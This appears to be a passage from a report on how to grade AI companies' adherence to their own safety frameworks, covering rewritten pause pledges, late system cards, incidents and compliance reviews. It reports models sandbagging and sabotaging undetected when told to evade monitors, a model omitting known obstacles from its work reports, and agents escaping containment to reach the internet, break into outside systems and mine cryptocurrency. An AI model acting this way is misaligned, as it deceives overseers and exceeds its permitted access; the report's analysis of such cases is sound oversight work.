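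At the Critical level, the main instruction in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI hadn't written that standard when it published the framework in April 2025. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

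On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements and continued the rest under closer monitoring. On 28 August it restarted a large training run, which it had held back until new safety and security requirements were in place. It announced the Critical designation on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September.

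OpenAI did not halt all development, but it has two reasonable defences. It may not have known until late August that Astra was Critical. Also, the instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, which it doesn't have to publish. If the requirements it announced on 7 August amounted to one, it could continue any work that met them.

The timing makes the second defence doubtful. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had spent the weeks after the July incident defining stronger security requirements and had started to implement them. It still planned to revise the framework. So OpenAI may have been developing a model it suspected was Critical while still deciding what the Critical standard should be. A grader would need OpenAI's internal records to settle this.

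OpenAI also had to reduce the risk enough to justify further development and release. It says it did, and some evidence supports this. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

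But OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable across settings.

The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but sets no figure for how much risk may remain. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, so it is hard to imagine evidence that would show a breach of this requirement before a disaster. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analyzed the framework and reached the conclusion that gives their paper its title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The "kept" verdict for Astra's safeguards therefore mostly means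 that OpenAI followed its process and was satisfied with the result.

### The promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic made the most prominent change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards that a dangerous model required. Version 2.2 had already let Anthropic lower those requirements if a competitor had dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

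Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take its place at the frontier, and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it first adopted the policy. The change since then seems to be that the models were closer to the thresholds and Anthropic had more to lose from a pause.

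Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's own employees had to judge whether a model was dangerous, and finding that it was could have forced the company into a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. If he is right about the incentive, removing the pledge could make the company more honest in its test reports.

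But his argument would count against almost any burdensome promise that a company enforces on itself. Another remedy would be to keep the pledge and let an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic might correctly reply that this wouldn't solve the problem of stopping alone, but then the case for dropping the pledge rests mainly on Kaplan's reason.

Gallagher partly agrees with Kaplan. She writes that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, not because its requirements were wrong. But she notes that two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. In their view, the investors and computing firms that pay for huge training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

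OpenAI has kept its instruction to halt, but its framework has a similar clause on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the competitor and share information to support that claim. This is better than a general right to match rivals, since an outsider would at least know when OpenAI had used the clause. But if two companies had the same clause, each could respond to the other's reductions by lowering its own safeguards to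 just above the other's new level. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it explained its decision to release Astra.

The Future of Life Institute also criticizes Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause. Its reviewers called the retreat by all four companies a "moving goalpost", and the institute adds that some of them made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

The four changes are not equal. Anthropic removed its pledge and explained why, whereas OpenAI kept its instruction to halt and can lower its safeguards only under stated conditions. Google DeepMind and Meta had made weaker promises to begin with, because their frameworks contained escape clauses. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar distinction in its recommendations. It asks Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back" and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", but its main requests to OpenAI and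 Meta concern other things, such as measurable thresholds.

### Is it a breach to revise a promise before it applies?

A company hasn't broken a promise, in the ordinary sense, if the condition was never met. The companies also warned readers that these documents would change. OpenAI called the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document", and the Seoul commitments allow changes if the company explains them.

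But people rely on a conditional promise before its condition is met. A government may decide it doesn't need to legislate yet, or an engineer may choose one employer over another. If the company can withdraw the promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep, both relied on something much weaker than they thought. "Rewritten" is therefore a better label than "kept" or "broken", though a grader still has to decide how many points to deduct.

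Suppose Corvane, the invented company, has made four promises about dangerous models, including one to stop training. In June it drops that promise. In August one of its models crosses the threshold, and Corvane keeps the other three promises but continues training. A competitor that only ever made those three promises does the same.

| Text that the grader uses | Corvane | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
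| Current text | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Strongest earlier version | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Text in force up to a year earlier | 3 of 4 (75%), rising to 100% next June | 3 of 3 (100%) |

If a grader uses the current text, Corvane can delete the promise without penalty, even on the day before it applies. Grading against the strongest earlier version prevents this, but it also penalises corrections. If a rule encouraged staff to understate what a model can do, as Karnofsky fears, the grader would penalise Corvane forever for removing it. Companies would also learn to promise less in their first drafts.

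Under the third method, a promise still counts for a year after the company withdraws it. Corvane can still change its mind, but it has to do so well before the model arrives. A year is an arbitrary choice, and perhaps too short for promises that governments have relied on. Corvane also still scores lower than a competitor that behaved identically, which some people will consider unfair, although Corvane did benefit from the reputation that the fourth promise brought.

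This method would change some of the verdicts above. Anthropic narrowed its security requirement about a week before it activated ASL-3, so a grader would apply the older requirement and ask whether Anthropic could have stopped theft by employees with privileged access. Outsiders can't tell, so the verdict would become unclear. If an Anthropic model met one of the old pause conditions before February 2027, the grader would also ask whether the company had paused. The verdict on Astra would stay the same because OpenAI's framework was more than a year old.

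A grader should also check whether a revision affects the document a company uses to comply with the law. Gallagher reports that shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to comply with it. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause pledge without weakening any promise that the state might enforce.

### Pauses that no text clearly required

OpenAI also showed restraint in 2026 that it had not clearly promised. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it stopped running frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

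The framework didn't require this pause. OpenAI has promised only to check any evidence that its safeguards aren't working and to review the safeguards. OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company had strong reasons of its own to avoid another break-in, so the pause is weaker evidence of good judgement than one made before any accident. It still shows that OpenAI's executives will stop profitable work in some circumstances, which outsiders couldn't have known from the framework.

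OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. By then it suspected that Astra was Critical, so a grader could count the delay either as partial compliance with the promise to halt or as voluntary caution, but should not count it as both.

In September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error in the domain name system, which computers use to find websites, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November the company had only recently resumed training,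 after cutting off the models' internet access.

In late September OpenAI also said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI arguably had a duty to do this, since its framework requires strong protection against a Critical model that acts without permission. But the requirement is vague enough that OpenAI could probably have released the model and claimed to comply, so the decision deserves some credit.

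OpenAI skipped that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the card's main findings, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is Critical in cybersecurity and is the first OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. For a High self-improvement rating, the framework requires only strong security, and OpenAI says it strengthened its internal security.

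The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI made the model less willing to answer high-risk requests after finding that it had become easier to trick. The omissions in its reports resemble one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, though OpenAI may have found GPT-6.1 much worse. A grader who gave full marks for the shelving in September should probably have reconsidered that grade in November.

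The day after the release, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it believed the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. It described this as a judgement based on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. If OpenAI reconnects its training runs to the internet next year without first having made the practice a commitment, a grader who scores adherence will have no broken promise to record.

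## Which lapses and incidents count as evidence, and how much is each worth?

Companies can act carelessly without breaking a promise, so a grader who scores conduct also has to look at lapses and incidents. A lapse is a failure to do something promised or expected, such as publishing a report, whether or not harm followed. An incident is an event in which a company's AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm.

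A lapse or an incident is good evidence of carelessness only if careful companies rarely have one. Suppose a grader starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and guesses that in a given year 60% of careless companies publish a system card late, against 20% of careful ones. After seeing a late card, the grader should raise the probability that the company is careless to 75%. A lawsuit over a user's death is much weaker evidence if nearly every company with hundreds of millions of users eventually faces one. If the grader guesses that 95% of careless companies and 80% of careful ones will face such a lawsuit, the probability rises only to 54%. These percentages are invented, but a grader who marks a company down for an event is implicitly guessing at percentages like them.

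### Late and missing system cards

Between March and July 2025, three companies released prominent models without a system card.

| Model | Release | What the company published | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March | A six-page card on 16 April, and a longer report in late June | The detailed report would come with the final version |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | It is "not a frontier model" |
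| xAI's Grok 4 | July | A card dated 20 August | None |

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three relevant promises Google had made. At the White House in 2023, it agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Later that year, it accepted a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting on what AI systems can and can't do. In Seoul, it promised to be open about how it assesses risks and to explain what part outsiders such as governments play.

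On 2 April, Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The card it published two weeks later did not mention outside testing. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on 28 April without naming them, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns against the company, but the timeline's dates are easy to check against Google's documents.

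In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested its models, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The statement she quotes doesn't make clear whether the institute had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release.

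Whether Google broke a promise is less clear than the letter suggests. None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote sets a deadline, and Google called the early version a preview. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, which would remove that ambiguity for future releases. Still, the delay was at least a lapse, though perhaps not a breach, because a safety report is of little use to people who have already been using the model for three weeks.

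OpenAI's case is weaker evidence. According to AllSides (2025), OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 saying it beat some of the company's existing models, particularly at programming, and a spokesperson then told TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model. Nolan reports the company's reason, that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The revised White House text covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so OpenAI probably had no duty under it to publish anything.

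OpenAI decided for itself what counts as a frontier model, which complicates grading. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company later put GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT for paying subscribers and opened a web page for safety test results, which it said it would update more often. A grader could count that page as a partial remedy.

xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the ones in Seoul. It did not answer questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

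The eventual card made the delay look worse. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI calls the model's biology skills its area of highest concern. Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts score about 22%. xAI says it had put filters on biological and chemical requests, but the card describes the versions on sale in August, so outsiders can't tell from it which protections were in place during the first six weeks.

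Futurism reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in July that Google and OpenAI at least tested their models before release and documented the results, whereas xAI did not. Marks works for a competitor, and Hendrycks disputed the claim about testing, but the distinction between failing to test and failing to publish is useful for graders. A company that tested on time but was slow to write up the results deprived the public of some information, while one that never tested didn't know what it was releasing. Outsiders can't tell which happened until the card appears, and a company that publishes nothing should not get the benefit of the doubt indefinitely.

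xAI has since improved. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from AI Lab Watch, calls the August 2025 card the company's first. A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a contents list, a date of 12 August and a log of corrections made five days afterwards. One of them corrects the result on MASK, the honesty test in xAI's own deployment rule. A public correction of that kind is a small point in the company's favour, and a grader who only checked whether a card existed would miss it.

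### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called this "reckless". Some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

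All of this comes from one Financial Times article, so a grader should count it once even if it appears in several newspapers. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (Investing.com, 2025) notes that the article relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Having eight sources makes the account harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, but they are anonymous, and readers can't tell which models they worked on.

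When a journalist asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published four days after the story appeared. The journalist had asked about the company's past conduct, but the framework covers what it intends to do.

Less time doesn't always mean less testing, since a company can automate tests that people used to run by hand. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI the best marks of any company for risk assessment in 2026, partly for the breadth of its tests. But OpenAI also told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so its staff were using a model widely before outsiders had finished checking it. This doesn't confirm the Financial Times report, which was about testing time before release.

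A modest deduction seems right for a report like this. The grader could also ask every company how many days outside testers had with each model, and publish the answers. Corvane, the invented company, promised testers a month and gave them five days, so a single date would be enough to decide its case. OpenAI's critics have no such promise to compare with the reported figure.

### Agents that acted outside their limits

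Documents and test schedules are indirect evidence of how careful a developer is. Graders got more direct evidence in 2026, when AI agents did things their developers had not asked for or allowed.

During a training run at Alibaba, an agent called ROME probed internal networks, connected to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught this activity, which the research team had not noticed. The team then described the episode in a paper. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel said that Alibaba had "properly addressed it".

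The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was more serious because it had an outside victim. METR published an investigation in August, and OpenAI responded with the security changes and training pauses described in the previous section.

Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations. A grader would want to know how long the breaches went unnoticed and how soon Anthropic told the organisations. A company that reports such an incident deserves credit, though it can still look worse than a competitor that stayed silent.

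A grader can learn more from these events than from most user harms, because the company chose the training setup, the agent's tools and the monitoring, and can't easily blame a customer. Even a careful company could have one, since the behaviour is new and hard to predict, but a second escape is harder to excuse. Another OpenAI model reached the internet in September, which suggested that the July repairs were incomplete, though the quick alert suggested that the monitoring worked. A grader should probably record these two findings separately, because an average would hide the difference between weak containment and working monitoring.

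OpenAI's C for current harms doesn't reflect the July break-in, which happened after the Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition.

### Allegations, settlements and findings

The institute's indicator on major incidents consists of about three pages of short case histories. They cover publicly reported events in which a company's AI products caused serious harm or could have done so, and a filed lawsuit can sit next to a jury's verdict. By June 2026 the main legal cases stood as follows:

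| Status | Cases in the indicator |
|---|---|
| Allegation | Lawsuits over deaths against OpenAI and Google; a class action against xAI; a criminal investigation of OpenAI in Florida |
| Settlement | Five lawsuits against Character.AI and Google |
| Finding | A jury verdict against Meta in New Mexico |

Most of the lawsuits over deaths still rest on unproven allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, say ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. They later amended their claim to allege that OpenAI deliberately removed safety protocols in the months before he died. Another couple say the chatbot told their 19-year-old son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. OpenAI replied in that case that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company had since replaced the version he used.

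A father suing Google says its Gemini chatbot drove his son to suicide by simulating a romantic relationship. Google says Gemini told the son it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Both accounts could be true, in which case a grader would have to decide whether the referrals were enough.

The Future of Life Institute reports that its experts lowered OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades partly because of such cases, which the experts were careful to call alleged. But a deduction for an allegation lowers the average as much as one for a proven fault, and readers can't tell from the letter grade which kind of deduction was made.

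Character.AI, founded by former Google employees, settled five lawsuits together with Google in 2026. One concerned a 14-year-old who killed himself after becoming dependent on a chatbot. His mother argued that Google helped create the product by contributing money, staff and technology, while Google said Character.AI was a separate company that ran its own models. The settlement left that dispute unresolved. Companies may settle even a weak case to avoid publicity, so a settlement adds only a little evidence to the original allegation.

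The New Mexico verdict is the only one in the indicator, and it's less relevant to AI than it appears. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. It ordered the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in all, which implies 75,000 violations. Separately, court filings alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to romantic and sexual chatbots despite repeated warnings from staff. Meta called this inaccurate, and before the trial it asked the judge to exclude mentions of AI chatbots. The verdict is good evidence about how Meta treats children on its platforms, but a grader shouldn't treat it as a finding that the chatbots caused harm.

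Graders don't always need to wait for courts, though. In January 2026, over the 24 hours covered by Bloomberg's figures, Grok made roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on the social network X. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. The class action brought by three teenagers will decide what xAI owes them, but graders don't need its outcome to conclude that Grok made sexualised images of real people, because xAI announced restrictions on making them.

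In other cases, the harm is certain but the company's part in it is unclear. A strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed 175 to 180 people, according to the indicator. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's Claude, which the US military used through another company's targeting system, may have been involved. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military was still investigating when the institute collected its evidence. The strike is among the gravest events in the record, but a grader can say very little about Anthropic's share of responsibility.

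Panel members have no fixed rule for cases like these. The grading scale for the domain runs from "No meaningful safety failures" for an A to "Widespread failures" for an F. It covers how often models fail, how robust they are and whether the company controls serious harms. It doesn't mention honesty or repair, although the indicator is supposed to assess the company's response.

### What a grader has to decide

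A more explicit method would score several aspects of each event separately. One is severity, for which ESG raters already have scales. The grader has to decide whether to count only the harm that happened or also the harm that could have happened. ROME's mining used some of Alibaba's computing time, but an agent that looks for ways out of its network could do far more harm another time.

Causal responsibility is harder to judge. Florida's attorney general says ChatGPT gave "significant advice" to the man behind a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that the chatbot gave facts anyone could find in public sources. If that is right, the shooting might have happened anyway. That reduces OpenAI's responsibility but doesn't necessarily remove it, because convenience can matter to someone planning a crime.

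The grader should also ask what the company knew beforehand. Written warnings from its own staff are among the best evidence, because they show that the company had the relevant information and did too little with it. The grader should consider separately whether the company broke a stated promise, since a company can ignore an obvious danger that it never promised to deal with, or break a promise over something trivial.

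Disclosure and repair also need separate scores, as DeepSeek's exposed database shows. Outside researchers found that the company had left more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone. DeepSeek closed the gap within about half an hour of their first attempts to make contact, but it never replied to them. In 2025, after Anthropic detected what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude in attacks on about thirty targets, it banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report. Critics said the report lacked the technical detail that security experts needed to verify it, but Anthropic still disclosed more than DeepSeek had.

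A lapse that might have been a one-off becomes stronger evidence when the company has another, and a grader who judges each lapse separately will keep excusing them as one-offs. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and by Gallagher's account of the Deep Think update, the public later appears to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days in February 2026. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, a few months before it launched GPT-4.1 without one.

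Finally, the grader has to decide how long an event counts. One option is to halve its weight at regular intervals:

weight after *t* years = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the number of years the weight takes to halve. If *h* is two, an event counts for about 71% of its original weight after one year and 50% after two. If *h* is one, those figures are 50% and 25%. A short half-life rewards companies for reforming, but court cases can take years. The mother of the 14-year-old sued in 2024 and settled in 2026, so with *h* at one year, most of the event's weight would have gone before the case ended. It would be reasonable to start reducing the weight only when the company has fixed the problem. Companies would then have a reason to fix problems quickly, and any they left unfixed would keep their full weight.

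### Two incidents scored

In 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured nearly 30 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to reports cited by the Future of Life Institute, twelve OpenAI employees had flagged the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT as showing an imminent risk to others and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police. The suspect opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect, and carried on planning.

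OpenAI first said the account hadn't met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. The company loosened its criteria for contacting the police, brought in mental-health experts and promised Canadian police a direct contact.

The table compares this with the Grok images. Graders score each criterion from 0, which means nothing counts against the company, to 3. Each pair shows the score a lenient but reasonable grader might give, followed by the score a strict one might give.

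| Criterion | Grok images | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2–3 | 3–3 |
| Causal responsibility | 2–3 | 0–2 |
| Foreseeability | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Breach of a stated promise | 1–3 | 0–1 |
| Poor disclosure | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Poor repair | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| Repetition | 0–2 | 1–3 |
| Total out of 21 | 11–20 | 7–17 |

The graders nearly agree about severity but disagree more about what xAI had promised. The company said in the Grok 4 card that it filtered out requests for child sexual abuse material and had told the model to refuse them. A strict grader would call the images a clear breach, while a lenient one would answer that the card reports no tests of image generation and that the tool on X may have been a different system with different filters.

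xAI's response scores badly with both. On 4 January it blamed users and threatened them with consequences. On 15 January it announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. The Guardian reported a day later that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. Even a lenient grader, who gives xAI credit for acting at all, would have trouble calling that a complete repair.

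Whether a lapse counts as a repeat depends on how the grader defines the fault. Six months earlier, a previous version of Grok had praised Hitler, and Nolan reports that xAI apologised and adjusted its instructions to the model. A grader looking for a pattern of releasing first and fixing later would count that incident, while one looking for repeated misuse of images would ignore it.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people disagree most about causation, foreseeability, disclosure and repetition. The strict view is that twelve employees saw the danger, the company overruled them, and eight people died. The lenient view starts from the fact that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users must produce many alarming conversations. Outsiders don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged that year, or how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. If one in ten thousand did, reporting them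 all would have sent the police to thousands of harmless people, and OpenAI's threshold may have been a defensible attempt to avoid that. The police also might not have prevented the attack if OpenAI had alerted them.

Still, twelve people who had read the conversations reportedly thought this account was different. That counts for more than a general point about numbers, so I would put foreseeability nearer to 3 than to 1.

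Adding up the scores can penalize a company for harm the grader thinks it didn't cause. A lenient grader who gives OpenAI no causal responsibility for Tumbler Ridge still counts seven points against it, three of them for severity. It makes more sense to use responsibility as a multiplier. If we divide the responsibility score by three and multiply it by the sum of the other six scores, the Grok images get 6 to 17 points out of 18 and Tumbler Ridge gets 0 to 10.

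The images rank as worse under either method, as long as the same grader scores both events. If a strict grader scored OpenAI and a lenient one scored xAI, Tumbler Ridge would look worse, by 17 to 11 or 10 to 6 depending on the method. Outsiders couldn't detect such a mismatch on a panel whose members choose their own weights and keep their grades private.

### Popular products and closely watched companies

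Developers' incident totals wouldn't be comparable even if everyone agreed about each event. Only reported incidents are on record, and the number of reports depends on how many people use a product and how many are watching it.

Suppose two companies are equally careful, and each year one in 10 million of their users comes to serious harm. One company has 500 million users and the other has 10 million, so the first averages 50 cases a year and the second averages one. Journalists, lawyers and researchers uncover 80% of the first company's cases but only 20% of the second's. On average, the public will hear of 40 cases a year at the large company and 0.2 at the small one, a ratio of 200 to 1 between companies that take the same care. In about 82% of years, the small company would have no reported cases.

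Dividing by the number of users would remove most of this difference, but the large company would still look four times as bad because of the extra attention. Graders also rarely have good figures on use. Mistral and others let people download their models, and once somebody runs a copy on their own computer, the developer has no conversations to flag and may never hear about any harm that results.

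The Future of Life Institute's record fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. OpenAI, whose chatbot is probably the most widely used, has by far the longest entry, with five cases of death or violence. Mistral's only entry is about hackers who stole its source code and training data. The panel evidently considered more than the number of cases, because it gave OpenAI a C for current harms and Mistral an F, largely on benchmark results. The institute also admits that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the real harm.

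Graders shouldn't excuse large companies altogether. Harm to fifty people matters just as much when a company has 500 million users, and a company that size has more money and more warning than its smaller competitors. If the grade is meant to measure harm to the public, the grader should use the raw total. If it's meant to measure care, the grader needs a rate or, failing that, should give more weight to what the company knew and how it responded than to the number of cases.

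Documentation lapses mostly don't have this problem. Anyone can look up whether and when a release got a system card, and the number of releases is public. A grader can say that a company was late for two launches out of eight and compare that fairly with a competitor's record, whatever the size of the two companies. A late card is much less serious than a death, but it may be better evidence of a company's habits than a lawsuit whose facts nobody has established.

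## Who can check whether a company follows its own framework?

Anyone can look up the date on a system card, but most of the promises in a safety framework concern work that outsiders never see. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, depended partly on how widely OpenAI's own staff used the model, which only someone with access to internal records could check.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies hire outsiders to check whether they follow their frameworks, a process they call a compliance review. The review doesn't assess the framework's quality, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Similar reviews are routine in finance, aviation and nuclear power, and Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews by May 2025. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also provided for outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, though that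 mainly tests the company's reasoning about danger.

### The reviewers and their access

No existing type of firm has all the skills for this work. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling confidential information, but say these firms know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but have never done a compliance review. The paper's middle option is to hire one accounting firm and one evaluation group. Law firms can offer legal privilege, which may keep the findings confidential. That could appeal to a company, but a scorecard couldn't use findings that were kept confidential.

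Organisation charts and board minutes can't show reviewers whether the safeguards work, but deeper access to a company's staff and systems has risks. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to get into Capital One's stored banking data.

The paper also describes a "minimalist" review that leading companies could manage on their first attempt. A Big Four firm would read high-level documents at a time the company chose. The company would announce only that a review had taken place, and it wouldn't have to delay anything if the result was bad. This might help managers find problems, but a grader would learn almost nothing from it.

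### Three ways to assess compliance

Homewood and colleagues give an example of a commitment that a framework might contain: "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". A capabilities report describes what a model can do. Suppose Corvane, the invented company, makes this promise. On the evening before a launch, it emails the report to one colleague and one friendly professor, who both reply that it looks fine. The reviewer could assess this in three ways:

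| Method | What the reviewer asks | Likely result for Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the commitment directly | Did the company ask for feedback from inside and outside? | Compliant |
| Turn it into a control | Did two outside experts get the full report at least ten working days before the release decision, and are their comments and the company's replies on file? | Not implemented |
| Use a maturity model | How well established is the process, on a scale from 1 to 5? | Level 1, against a target of 3 |

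Grading the commitment directly takes little work, and the public can match each result to a sentence in the framework. But the reviewer has to decide what a vague sentence requires, and Corvane would pass under a generous reading.

A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure that reduces a risk. To write one, the company first states the control's objective, which here might be that independent people have challenged the report before anyone decides to release the model. It then specifies who does what, by when, and what record they leave. The reviewer can check emails and meeting minutes and answer yes or no on whether the company followed the control. Finance and technology companies already work this way, so there are standards to borrow from.

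Controls take a lot of work to write, though, and rigid ones may not suit new risks. The company or its contractor also writes them, so Corvane could set a deadline of one hour instead of ten days. A scorecard's graders would need to see the controls as well as the result.

Reviewers usually test only a random sample of controls, so they can miss failures. If Corvane had 40 controls and had failed to implement four of them, a reviewer who tested ten would have a 30% chance of missing all four. Testing 20 would reduce that to about 5%.

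A maturity model describes how reliably a company carries out a process. In the paper's version, a process at level 1 is informal and inconsistent, while at level 3 the company has fully defined it and follows it every time. Level 5 is best in class. This gives the company a reason to keep improving after it meets the minimum, but somebody has to define five levels for every process. Homewood and colleagues think five levels are probably more than a compliance review needs, because compliance requires only one of them. For a scorecard, controls seem the best of the three, as long as the company publishes them.

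### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 was the first US law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also forbids them to make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. This ban is useful because when a company says its safeguards are in place, the state has a specific claim to test. But the law doesn't require an outside audit, and the summaries of internal risk assessments that companies send to the state are confidential.

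In the European Union, developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice must assess their own adherence at least once a year and report any failures to the regulator. Since August 2026, the regulator has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public may see only summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish and follow a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' Senate Bill 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits could give graders their first regular outside evidence of whether developers follow their frameworks, if developers have to publish enough of the results.

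### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

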